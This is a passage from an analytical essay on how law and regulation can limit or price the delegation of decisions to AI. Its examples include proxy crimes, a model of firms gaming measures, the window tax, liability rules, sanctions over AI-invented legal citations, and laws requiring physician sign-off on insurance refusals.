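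The main objection to these laws is that they convict innocent people. A prosecutor has to prove only the visible conduct beyond reasonable doubt, not the wrongdoing that justified the law. Some defendants in New York faced conviction for possessing a screwdriver. In 1956, a US federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had a sledgehammer, an axe and two wrecking bars in the boot of his car. The judge reasoned that possessing tools with many lawful uses had no "rational connection" with criminal intent, although possessing opium might.

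This resembles Holmstrom's test, because something that innocent people often carry is weak evidence of a crime. But a contract can respond to weak evidence with a small change in pay, whereas a criminal court must convict or acquit. How much doubt a court should accept is partly a moral question. Bystranowski (2017) argues in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent* that people who think punishment must be deserved have strong reasons to demand a high standard of proof, while those who judge punishment by its effects may sometimes accept a lower one.

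A rule against a proxy for delegation would also penalise people who had not delegated. A ban on approvals under 15 seconds, for example, would penalise a physician who passes 380 routine claims at ten seconds each so she can study the other 20. Bystranowski and Mungan recommend giving people charged with a proxy crime an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid conviction by proving a further fact. The physician could produce her notes on the 20 difficult claims. The regulator could also replace the penalty with a small fee for each fast approval, so that she would still pay for something harmless but nobody would treat her as an offender.

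### A model of gaming

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that an agent may be able to manipulate the measure itself, and that incentives should then balance the resources wasted on manipulation against the real work they encourage. A small, purely illustrative model makes this trade-off easier to see.

A firm chooses an amount of delegation *d* and gains *bd* − *d*²/2 from it, where *b* is the amount it would choose without regulation. The regulator cannot see *d*. It sees a report *x* = *d* − *g*, where *g* is the amount by which the firm has gamed the report. Gaming costs the firm γ*g*²/2, so a higher γ makes gaming more expensive. The regulator charges *t* for each unit of *x*. The firm's profit is

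*bd* − *d*²/2 − *t*(*d* − *g*) − γ*g*²/2.

The firm reduces delegation until one more unit would bring in as much as the charge, so *b* − *d* = *t* and *d* = *b* − *t*. It games the proxy until one more unit of gaming would cost as much as it saves, so γ*g* = *t* and *g* = *t*/γ. The measured fall is *t* + *t*/γ, where *t* is the real reduction in delegation and *t*/γ is gaming. The real share of the fall is γ/(1 + γ).

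With *b* = 10 and *t* = 1, the results are:

| Cost of gaming (γ) | Actual delegation (*d*) | Reported delegation (*x*) | Real share of the measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 9 | 8.75 | 80% |

When gaming is cheap, delegation appears to the regulator to fall by half but actually falls by only a tenth. The policy that appears to reduce delegation the most is no more effective than the others. It is also the most wasteful, because the firm games so much more that it spends 2 on gaming when γ is 0.25, compared with 0.125 when γ is 4.

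Actual delegation is the same in all three rows because a charge rewards every real reduction, however much the firm also games. If the regulator instead sets a fixed limit, ordering the firm to bring its report down from 10 to 5, the firm chooses the cheapest mix of real change and gaming. It cuts delegation by 1 and games the other 4 when γ = 0.25, but cuts delegation by 4 and games only 1 when γ = 4. So a regulator that sets a limit has more reason to worry about cheap gaming than one that sets a charge.

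The constant shares depend on the simple cost formulas. In practice, a firm might be able to exploit the first loophole at no cost but find the next one impossible to exploit, or it might pay once for software that produces false records for every claim.

### Bricked-up windows

Between 1696 and 1851, the English government taxed houses according to their number of windows. Parliament used windows as a sign of a house's value, and so of the occupant's ability to pay. Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, explain that an earlier tax on hearths had angered people because collectors had to enter their homes, whereas a collector could count windows from the street. But windows were not a very accurate proxy for value. Adam Smith pointed out that a cheap country house could have more windows than an expensive house in London.

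From 1747, a house with nine windows owed no window tax, while a house with ten owed sixpence on every window, so the tenth window cost five shillings. Oates and Schwab examined tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. Of these houses, 18.8% had exactly nine windows, while 4.2% had eight and 4.2% had ten. Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows in 1761. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different parts of England, but both have a peak just below the point where the tax began.

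Some owners boarded up their windows until the tax collector had gone. In 1747 Parliament set a fine of 20 shillings for each window that an owner reopened without notice, which was 20 to 40 times the tax on that window. In the model's terms, this raised γ, and evasion seems to have fallen considerably. Owners could still close a window permanently, which lowered their tax without reducing the wealth that Parliament had wanted to measure.

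The people who avoided the window tax were not always the ones harmed. Landlords paid the tax on large tenement buildings, so they blocked windows and left poor tenants without light or fresh air. Oates and Schwab simulated the tax and estimated that it reduced the average house from 16.2 windows to 14.1. They estimated the loss to households beyond the tax itself at 13.4% of the revenue, excluding the spread of disease in unventilated homes.

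A delegation rule that applied only above a threshold could have similar effects. An employer in New York City that gives its software score slightly less weight than its other criteria stays just below the threshold, like a homeowner who stopped at nine windows to avoid the window tax. If the health insurer gamed a rule on approval times by delaying the approve button for a minute, claimants would wait longer without anyone reading more files.

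### European fuel tests

In 2007, the European Union announced limits on the average carbon emissions of new cars, which it began to enforce in 2012. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory test, and many national taxes were based on the same results. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares these results with fuel use on the road, using data on 24 million fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of whom drove company cars.

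Official fuel use fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for models released in 2006 to less than 4 for those released in 2014. On the road, it fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 between the 2008 and 2014 models. The gap between the two measures grew from about 12% in the late 1990s to almost 55%. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the improvement in test results since the policy began was false.

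Carmakers could do this by removing optional equipment to make the test car lighter, taping over its seams, taking off the side mirrors, over-inflating the tyres, or tuning the engine for the speeds and accelerations in the test. The laboratories were formally independent, but carmakers funded them. The gap grew for every major carmaker in the data, and it remained large when Reynaert and Sallee controlled for driving conditions, the age of the car and the distance each driver covered. Different driving habits are therefore unlikely to explain most of it, although Reynaert and Sallee inferred gaming from the gap and did not observe the test preparations.

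If 35% of the measured improvement was real, the gaming model would put γ at about 0.54. The cars were still somewhat more efficient, so the policy partly worked. But calculating the real share required data on fuel purchases as well as the test results, because fuel purchases were a second measure that carmakers had not set out to improve.

Gaming can also benefit customers. Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that cheating on the test lowered the cost of meeting the limits, and that buyers gained more from lower prices than they lost by choosing cars on false information. The harm fell on the environment. An insurer that games a rule on delegation at little expense might likewise charge lower premiums. Most of its customers would then have little reason to object, but the people whose claims it wrongly refused would lose.

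### Less delegation without more authority

In the model, a fall in delegation from 10 to 9 counts as a success regardless of who or what makes the decisions AI no longer makes. The insurer might replace some AI drafts with a fixed rule that refuses every request for a certain operation, or have a manager tell the physicians what to sign. Delegation to AI would fall, but the physicians would have no more real authority than before. They might have less if the AI had given them useful information.

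A charge can also leave physicians too little time for the hardest claims. Suppose the insurer responds to a charge by removing the AI from 100,000 of its one million claims without hiring anyone. Each of the ten physicians now has 40 claims a day without an AI draft and 360 with one. If she spends ten minutes on each of the 40, she uses 400 minutes of her 480-minute day and has about 13 seconds for each of the other 360. Before the charge, she could have spent those 400 minutes on the 20 hardest claims, at 20 minutes each. If most of those 20 still come with an AI draft, she no longer has time to study them.

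To give every claim ten minutes, the insurer would need about 83 physicians instead of ten. A charge of $1 per AI draft would cost it at most $1 million a year. That is less than $14,000 for each of the 73 physicians it would need to add, so it would almost certainly pay the charge rather than hire them.

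## Liability for outcomes

A charge of $1 per AI draft costs the insurer the same whether the draft is right or wrong. Liability ties payment to mistakes. If a wrongful refusal harms a patient, the patient can sue, and a court can order the insurer, or the company that developed its AI system, to pay damages. Nobody has to measure the delegation first. The insurer decides how much human review to buy based on what its mistakes will cost.

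### How damages encourage care

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard economic model. A party that might cause harm spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Under strict liability the party pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, so it chooses the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

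A party that is liable for all the harm it causes bears both the cost of taking care and the cost of the harm. This is also the total cost to society, so the party has a reason to take exactly as much care as is worth taking. The court needs to observe only the harm.

Negligence, the more common rule, makes the party pay only if it took less care than the court requires. In the model this also produces the right level of care, but the court has to observe *x* and work out what *x* should have been. For the insurer, *x* is mostly the effort its physicians put into judging claims for themselves, which outsiders cannot see. A negligence case about a refused operation would therefore depend on whether the physician had read the file, which the court does not have to establish under strict liability.

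A negligence rule also does little to limit how much a firm delegates. An insurer that takes the required care owes nothing for the errors that remain, so it has no reason to consider them when it decides how many claims to run through its AI system. Under strict liability, it pays for those errors too.

Who pays matters because the developer and the deployer can prevent different mistakes. A developer can test its model on unusual cases, while a deployer can have a physician review the draft. If only the developer pays, the deployer has little reason to spend money on that review.

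### When liability works better than regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that did the harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation because the insurer is better placed to learn which kinds of claim its AI system handles badly and what a physician's time costs. A regulator that set one minimum review time for all claims would make it too long for routine claims and too short for difficult ones. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that a uniform standard causes the same problem across firms, because it makes low-risk parties take too much care and lets high-risk parties take too little. But he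 also considers a regulator that knows something the parties don't. If ten insurers use the same faulty model, each may see a few odd refusals, and only a regulator that collects complaints from all ten would notice the pattern.

Ability to pay depends on the defendant. A large health insurer can usually cover the damages for a wrongful refusal, but a start-up that sold it the software may not be able to.

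The chance of a suit is the weakest point. A claimant may not know that a refusal was wrong, let alone why. Shavell's companion model combines this problem with limited assets. If the probability of a suit is *q* and the party's assets are *y*, the party minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*).

It takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. In the model, combining liability with regulation is better unless these weaknesses are so severe that liability adds nothing.

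Administrative costs could favour either system. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that under negligence, courts act only when somebody complains of harm, whereas a regulator has to check conduct whether or not harm follows. But several estimates that Shavell cites put the cost of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A patient who wrongly loses $300 will rarely find it worth suing.

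### The law at the end of 2026

Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to treat an AI system as separate from the company that uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. He had a screenshot of the conversation, so he could prove the mistake without knowing how the airline supervised the software.

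California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies a similar principle to anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI. Defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame. The claimant still has to prove the rest of her case.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely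 financial loss. A patient whose condition worsened after an insurer refused to cover an operation might therefore have a claim against the AI system's developer, but a patient whose only loss was the price of the operation would not.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue over fault, including a deployer's fault. They would have gained access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault claims depend on national law. Europe has therefore made it easier to sue the company that built an AI system than the organisation that delegated a decision to it.

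In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be held liable for its customers' hiring decisions. Derek Mobley says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, and he alleges that its screening tools discriminate. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and the judge accepted this as support for his claim that the process was automated. In 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action, which applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. A collective action raises *q* because thousands of people who would never have sued alone can share one case.

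### Invented citations

The best natural test of liability for AI mistakes comes from the courts. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers who do not check them cite these cases in their briefs. Judges have punished lawyers for this since 2023, so there are now more than three years of sanctions to examine. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that reports error rates of 17% to 33% even for specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents.

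The French lawyer Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system made up. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reported 1,333 entries in late April 2026, up from about 90 a year earlier. The list had 1,455 on 17 May, and *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) counted 1,870 on 11 August. By 10 October there were 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. From April to October the list grew by about five entries a day, with no clear change in that rate.

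Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves. Despite sanctions, entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026.

Sanctions may still have made the problem smaller than it would have been, but the figures cannot show what would have happened without them. Many more lawyers now use AI, and opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases, so the number of detected errors could rise even if each AI-assisted brief had become more reliable. The list is also partly crowd-sourced and includes warnings as well as penalties. Nobody knows how many lawyers file AI-assisted briefs without trouble, so the count has no denominator, as with New York City's hiring audits.

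The usual penalty is small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, and the median was $3,000. If a lawyer whose time is worth $500 an hour needs three hours to check a brief, the check costs $1,500. A $3,000 penalty then justifies the check only if skipping it brings at least a 50% chance of a sanction.

The financial penalty is often the least serious consequence, though. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that a New York judge in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* entered a default judgment against a client whose lawyer had kept filing false citations, and that the lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. A federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience resigned over an AI-drafted brief, according to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*. Even a serious penalty does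 not always deter the person who receives it. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois court that fined a firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000. Another court had already sanctioned the same lawyer for at least 12 invalid citations.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell episode

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable law firms in the world, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that contained invented and misquoted authorities. Wilbur (2026) describes the case in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. The firm trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check all AI output independently. The lawyers did not follow these rules, and the firm's ordinary citation check missed the errors, which opposing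 counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner then found. On 18 April a senior partner apologised to the judge and attached a list of dozens of corrections, some of them clerical. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), the firm did not disclose who was responsible or whether it had disciplined anyone.

Sullivan & Cromwell could afford both the checking and any likely fine, and it had a reputation to protect, so a lack of money or motive doesn't explain the failure. Like a regulator, the firm could write a rule about checking but could not easily see whether its lawyers had checked. Liability gives an organisation a reason to supervise its staff but no new way to do it.

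### Delegation without a visible error

Judges in these cases generally punish false citations, not the use of AI. The judge in *Flycatcher* wrote that her court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing". One state's new court rule, which UNC Law Library quotes, likewise requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. A court can apply either approach without knowing how a brief was written.

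Once an error appears, however, a court can investigate the conduct behind it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints a ruling on Tricia Lindsay, a lawyer who had filed two briefs with invented cases. When the judge ordered her to describe in detail how she had drafted them, she replied that she manually checked citations against legal databases. The judge found this "obviously false", because any such check would have immediately shown that the cases were fake or the citations inaccurate. The judge imposed a $2,500 sanction. In another New York case, a brief still contained a chatbot's introduction to "a revised and more coherent version of the text". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), the magistrate judge used the AI drafting as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duties,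 not as an offence in itself.

An invented case is unusually good evidence of this kind. Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a case exists, and the opposing lawyer is paid to do so. Because the case does not exist, the lawyer who cited it cannot have read it. An insurer's wrongful refusal to cover surgery is much weaker evidence. Deciding whether the surgery was necessary may take an expert hours, no professional opponent reads the file unless the patient hires one, and even a careful physician sometimes gets it wrong.

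A lawyer can also remove the visible errors without doing more of the thinking. He could have AI write the whole argument, run an automated reference checker such as the one Charlotin offers, delete whatever it flags, and file a brief full of real cases he had never read. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* tried something like this with three rounds of AI review, and failed only because false citations got through. The judge held that submitting cases he hadn't read would have broken the rules even if they had all been real, but in that case nobody would have asked whether he had read them.

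According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk in Louisiana found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had produced with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original rulings, and fined him $1,000. As models and checking tools improve, fewer lawyers who work this way will get caught. That is a success if the aim is accurate briefs, but sanctions will do less and less to ensure that lawyers understand the arguments they present.

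### When removing the human is cheaper

The case against relying on liability is strongest when AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once machine-learning systems diagnose better than physicians, existing malpractice law will require their use as the standard of care. Physicians and machines may at first do better together because they make different mistakes, but the pressure to leave diagnosis to the machines grows as they improve. A physician who wrongly overrides a system with a better record than her own is in a worse legal position than one who followed it.

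A hypothetical example shows how this works for the insurer even under strict liability. Suppose a wrong decision costs the claimant $10,000, the AI system alone errs in 2% of cases, and a careful physician review costs $50. If the insurer pays for every error, review is worth buying only if it lowers the error rate by at least 0.5 percentage points ($50/$10,000). Physicians would therefore have to catch at least a quarter of the AI's errors without adding any of their own.

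If only one victim in ten sues, an error costs the insurer $1,000 on average. To pay for itself, review must then lower the error rate by 50/1,000, or 5 percentage points, which is impossible because the AI errs in only 2% of cases.

| AI error rate | Victims who sue | Expected damages per claim without review | Can a $50 review of every claim pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | $200 | Yes, if it removes a quarter of the errors |
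| 2% | One in ten | $20 | No |
| 0.4% | All | $40 | No |
| 0.4% | One in ten | $4 | No |

The insurer drops physician review if victims rarely sue or if the AI rarely errs, but better enforcement could correct only the first problem. Suppose review costs $50 million a year across a million claims. If the AI errs on 2% of claims and review halves the errors, it prevents $100 million of harm. The insurer still skips it when few victims sue, because it would save only $10 million in damages. If the AI errs on 0.4% of claims, the errors do $40 million of harm in total, so even perfect review would cost more than the harm it prevented. The insurer would then remove its physicians even under perfect enforcement, and on these figures it would be right to do so.

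Anyone who still wants physicians to decide must therefore have a reason other than reducing the errors that lead to claims today. Froomkin and colleagues worry that diagnosis could get worse in the long term if machines produce most of the data for training future systems and fewer physicians can audit it. In a passage quoted in *For Work / Against Work*, they say that demand for a specialty such as radiology "could shrink to near zero" in the longer run, and they expect medical students who care about pay to avoid it. Patients cannot sue today over this future loss of expertise.

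According to a comment published by Equitable Growth, physicians probably cannot disappear from diagnosis, because they judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. This is true as long as enough physicians keep the skill to judge. But a hospital could let a machine make every decision and employ a few experts to audit the results, and those experts would have no real authority over any individual patient's case.

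Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by physicians. This would stop a hospital from defending machine-only diagnosis by pointing to its low error rate. It would also give up the main advantage of liability, since a court would once again have to determine whether a physician had participated or merely signed off. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would instead limit a physician's duty to follow AI. She argues that better statistics alone do not create this duty, which arises only when the physician's institution has endorsed the system and the system is transparent enough for the physician to make an informed judgement. Her proposal would protect physicians who want to disagree with the system, but not those whose employers have decided they no longer need them.

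The calculation above also assumes that the insurer must review every claim or none. Suppose it can identify the 50,000 hardest claims, which contain half of the AI's 20,000 errors. The ten physicians could each review 20 of these a day, at a total cost of $2.5 million, or $50 a claim. If they catch half of the errors in this group, they prevent 5,000 wrong decisions and save the insurer $5 million in damages, even if only one victim in ten sues. So liability can give the insurer a financial reason to grant humans real authority over some claims while leaving the rest to the AI. This works only if the insurer can tell which claims are hard and the AI makes enough mistakes. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.4% and its errors were distributed in the same way, review would save only $1 million, less than it costs.

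Wrongfully refusing an insurance claim also saves the insurer money. If the treatment would have cost $4,000 and one victim in ten recovers $10,000, the insurer gains $3,000 on average from each wrongful refusal. Many American patients are in a worse position because ERISA, the federal employee benefits law that covers most employer health plans, generally limits a patient who wins to the benefit she should have received, sometimes with legal fees. An insurer that loses such a case pays little more than if it had approved the claim, so it has no financial reason to look for wrongful refusals, whether or not it uses physicians to do so.

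### Ways to avoid paying

A company can shield its assets from liability. The insurer might move claim decisions to a subsidiary with only $5 million. If one in ten of the 20,000 victims sues and wins, the subsidiary owes $20 million and cannot pay. Halving the errors would reduce the debt to $10 million, which it still could not pay, so reviewing claims would save it nothing. Shavell lists several responses to this "judgment-proof problem", including minimum assets for anyone who does risky work and liability for a party with some control over the one that cannot pay. Making the parent company pay would restore the parent's reason to review claims.

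Contracts can also move the cost away from the party that could prevent the error. Suppose the AI vendor agrees to reimburse 80% of the insurer's damages. The insurer then bears $2,000 of each $10,000 loss, so review must cut errors by 2.5 percentage points to pay for itself, again more than the AI's entire error rate. The vendor has a stronger reason to improve the model, but it can't see whether the physicians read the drafts. The vendor could demand access to the insurer's logs as a condition of the indemnity, or charge more when the insurer reviews less.

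Liability insurance raises the same problem. In Shavell's account, an insurer that can observe how much care its customer takes sets the premium accordingly, and the customer then takes the right amount of care. An insurer that cannot observe care usually sells partial cover, which leaves the customer with some reason to be careful, but less than it would have without insurance. Compulsory insurance would guarantee that victims of a thinly capitalised company got paid. A health insurer's own liability insurer might also check approval times and override rates more closely than a public agency would, but it would be checking for expensive errors. If claims histories showed that AI alone caused fewer losses than AI with ten hurried physicians, it would offer a lower premium to a customer that let the physicians go.

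Higher damages could make up for victims who never sue. If the probability of paying is *q*, courts can multiply damages by 1/*q*. When one victim in ten sues, an award of $100,000 for a $10,000 loss brings the insurer's expected cost back to $10,000 per error, and review is again worth its cost if it cuts the error rate by 0.5 percentage points. American courts can do this only to a limited extent. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $100,000 includes $90,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of nine to one, which is just below that threshold. If one victim in 20 sued, the necessary ratio would be 19 to one.

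Courts would also have to estimate *q*, which requires estimating how many wrongful refusals go unnoticed. Large awards attract more suits, so a multiplier that was right at first could soon be too high. Multiplied damages also would not deter a subsidiary that already cannot pay ordinary damages. Compulsory insurance may not solve this problem, since Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages.

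Multiplying damages does nothing if nobody sues. Suppose the AI system underpays each of a million claims by $30. The total harm is $30 million, but no single claimant would go to court over $30. A collective action could combine the claims if somebody discovered the pattern, but other harms have no identifiable victims who could join one. A party is normally liable only for losses it caused, so no patient could hold this insurer responsible for a statewide decline in physicians' skills to which its competitors also contributed.

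## Sign-off by a licensed human

Lawmakers who want physicians to decide insurance claims, even when an AI system makes few mistakes, can require a physician's sign-off. The rule applies to every claim, without anyone first having to suffer a loss, discover its cause and sue. The hypothetical insurer and its ten physicians already work under such a rule.

### What a licence adds to a signature

Any employee can sign a form, but when the law requires a licensed physician's signature, a regulator can look up the signer in a public register and find her years later, even if she has changed employers. She must also meet a professional standard of care that her employer cannot waive. A company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but a physician can no longer practise in a state if its medical board, which her employer does not control, revokes her licence.

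These threats are weaker for physicians who review claims than for those who treat patients. American courts do not always accept that a reviewer owes a duty of care to a patient she has never met. Insurers have also argued that their reviewers make coverage decisions and do not practise medicine, which would put them outside a medical board's jurisdiction. An Arizona appeals court rejected that argument in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), holding that an insurer's medical director made a medical decision when he refused to authorise a gallbladder operation, and that the board could review it.

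Licensed physicians are also scarce and expensive, and an insurer cannot use clerks instead. If every physician signed only what she had read, the number of physicians would limit the number of decisions, and the rule would restrain delegation without anyone having to measure it.

### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

In California, only a licensed clinician who is competent to judge the medical issues may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added requirements for AI and other software to that older rule. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A refusal letter to the provider must give the name and direct telephone number of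 the professional responsible. State officials can inspect the software and fine the health plan, and a plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

The rules for health plans limit how long a decision may take, usually to five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but they set no minimum time for reading a file.

They also let staff without a licence approve a request. Suppose the insurer's AI recommends approving 90% of the million claims. If only the other 100,000 need a physician's review, each of the ten physicians has 40 a day and can spend 12 minutes on each. At a refusal rate of 20%, they would have six minutes per claim. A rule that covers only refusals therefore makes real review much more feasible, and it gives the insurer a reason to approve doubtful claims. The AI would still settle 900,000 claims without a human. That matters little if the aim is to protect patients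 from wrongful refusals, but more if the aim is to keep people practised in judging claims.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity refusal individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The state already required the medical director who refused a treatment request to sign the refusal, according to a summary from the Arizona Legislature, so lawmakers evidently thought the signature was not enough. The law does not mention AI, and because it covers every source of recommendations, an insurer cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI. But the word "solely" causes the same problem as in European data protection law, because a physician who reads the AI's draft and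 glances at one page of the file has arguably not relied solely on the draft.

An earlier version of the Arizona Legislature's bill had two tougher clauses that are not in the law that passed. One banned using AI to refuse claims on medical grounds. The other made refusing a claim without individual review "unprofessional conduct", which would have tied the rule directly to the clinician's licence.

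According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen. Washington's law lets only licensed clinicians refuse prior authorisation on medical grounds and forbids insurers to rely solely on AI for such refusals, National Law Review reports.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it does not generally require a licence or a signature. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under a separate article, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these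 duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but has no entry for claims, so the insurer's system might fall outside it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A developer can supply the power with an override button and some of the knowledge with a clear display. But it cannot give her enough time to review each file, because the deployer decides how many files she gets. An AI system with an excellent override button could therefore satisfy the design rules even if an employer gave reviewers 72 seconds per file.

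Sign-off also depends on the human's competence. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should.

### Signing without reading

A physician's signature can involve very little review, as it did at the health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. Physicians then signed the refusals in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time. Over two months in 2022, physicians refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One physician refused 121,000, which would have taken her about ten years of full-time work at ten minutes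 each.

PXDX was more than a decade old, and a list of this kind does not need modern AI. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that no patient lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It denied that its doctors refused requests without examining them, but would not give details. Cigna measured the physicians' speed with monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared.

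Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, including a claim that Cigna breached its duty to members whose plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors operated the algorithm. The judge answered that the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide just because a medical director "pushes the button", according to Courthouse News. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna did.

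The lawsuit against Cigna shows how hard it is for patients to find out who decided their claim. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), three of the six patients lost the claims that depended on PXDX. A Cigna medical officer had declared that the system did not handle their cases, and they had no evidence to contradict her. Another patient said he had learned of the practice from ProPublica's article, five years after Cigna refused his claim. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial is due in November 2027.

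Mortgage companies had done something similar with affidavits. To repossess a home, a company often had to file a statement in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the loan. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* summarises five reviews by the US housing department's inspector general, who found that employees routinely swore to this without checking the records, a practice the press called robo-signing. An employee of the lender Ally claimed to have signed up to 400 documents a day, the same rate as the insurer's physicians. A Bank of America manager signed 67,908 in two years.

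In March 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general filed a $25 billion settlement with five mortgage companies, which the Justice Department called the largest federal-state civil settlement ever. According to the federal housing department, the settlement also covered deceptive practices in loan modifications, so the $25 billion was not for the false signatures alone. The mortgage companies' signers lacked the training and work history that their job titles implied, and a licence requirement would have excluded many of them. But Cigna's signers were qualified physicians, and they worked much faster than the mortgage signers.

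Engineering had a version of this problem before AI. American states generally allow engineers to seal only drawings they prepared or closely supervised. Engineers call sealing other people's work without that supervision "plan stamping", and licensing boards punish it.

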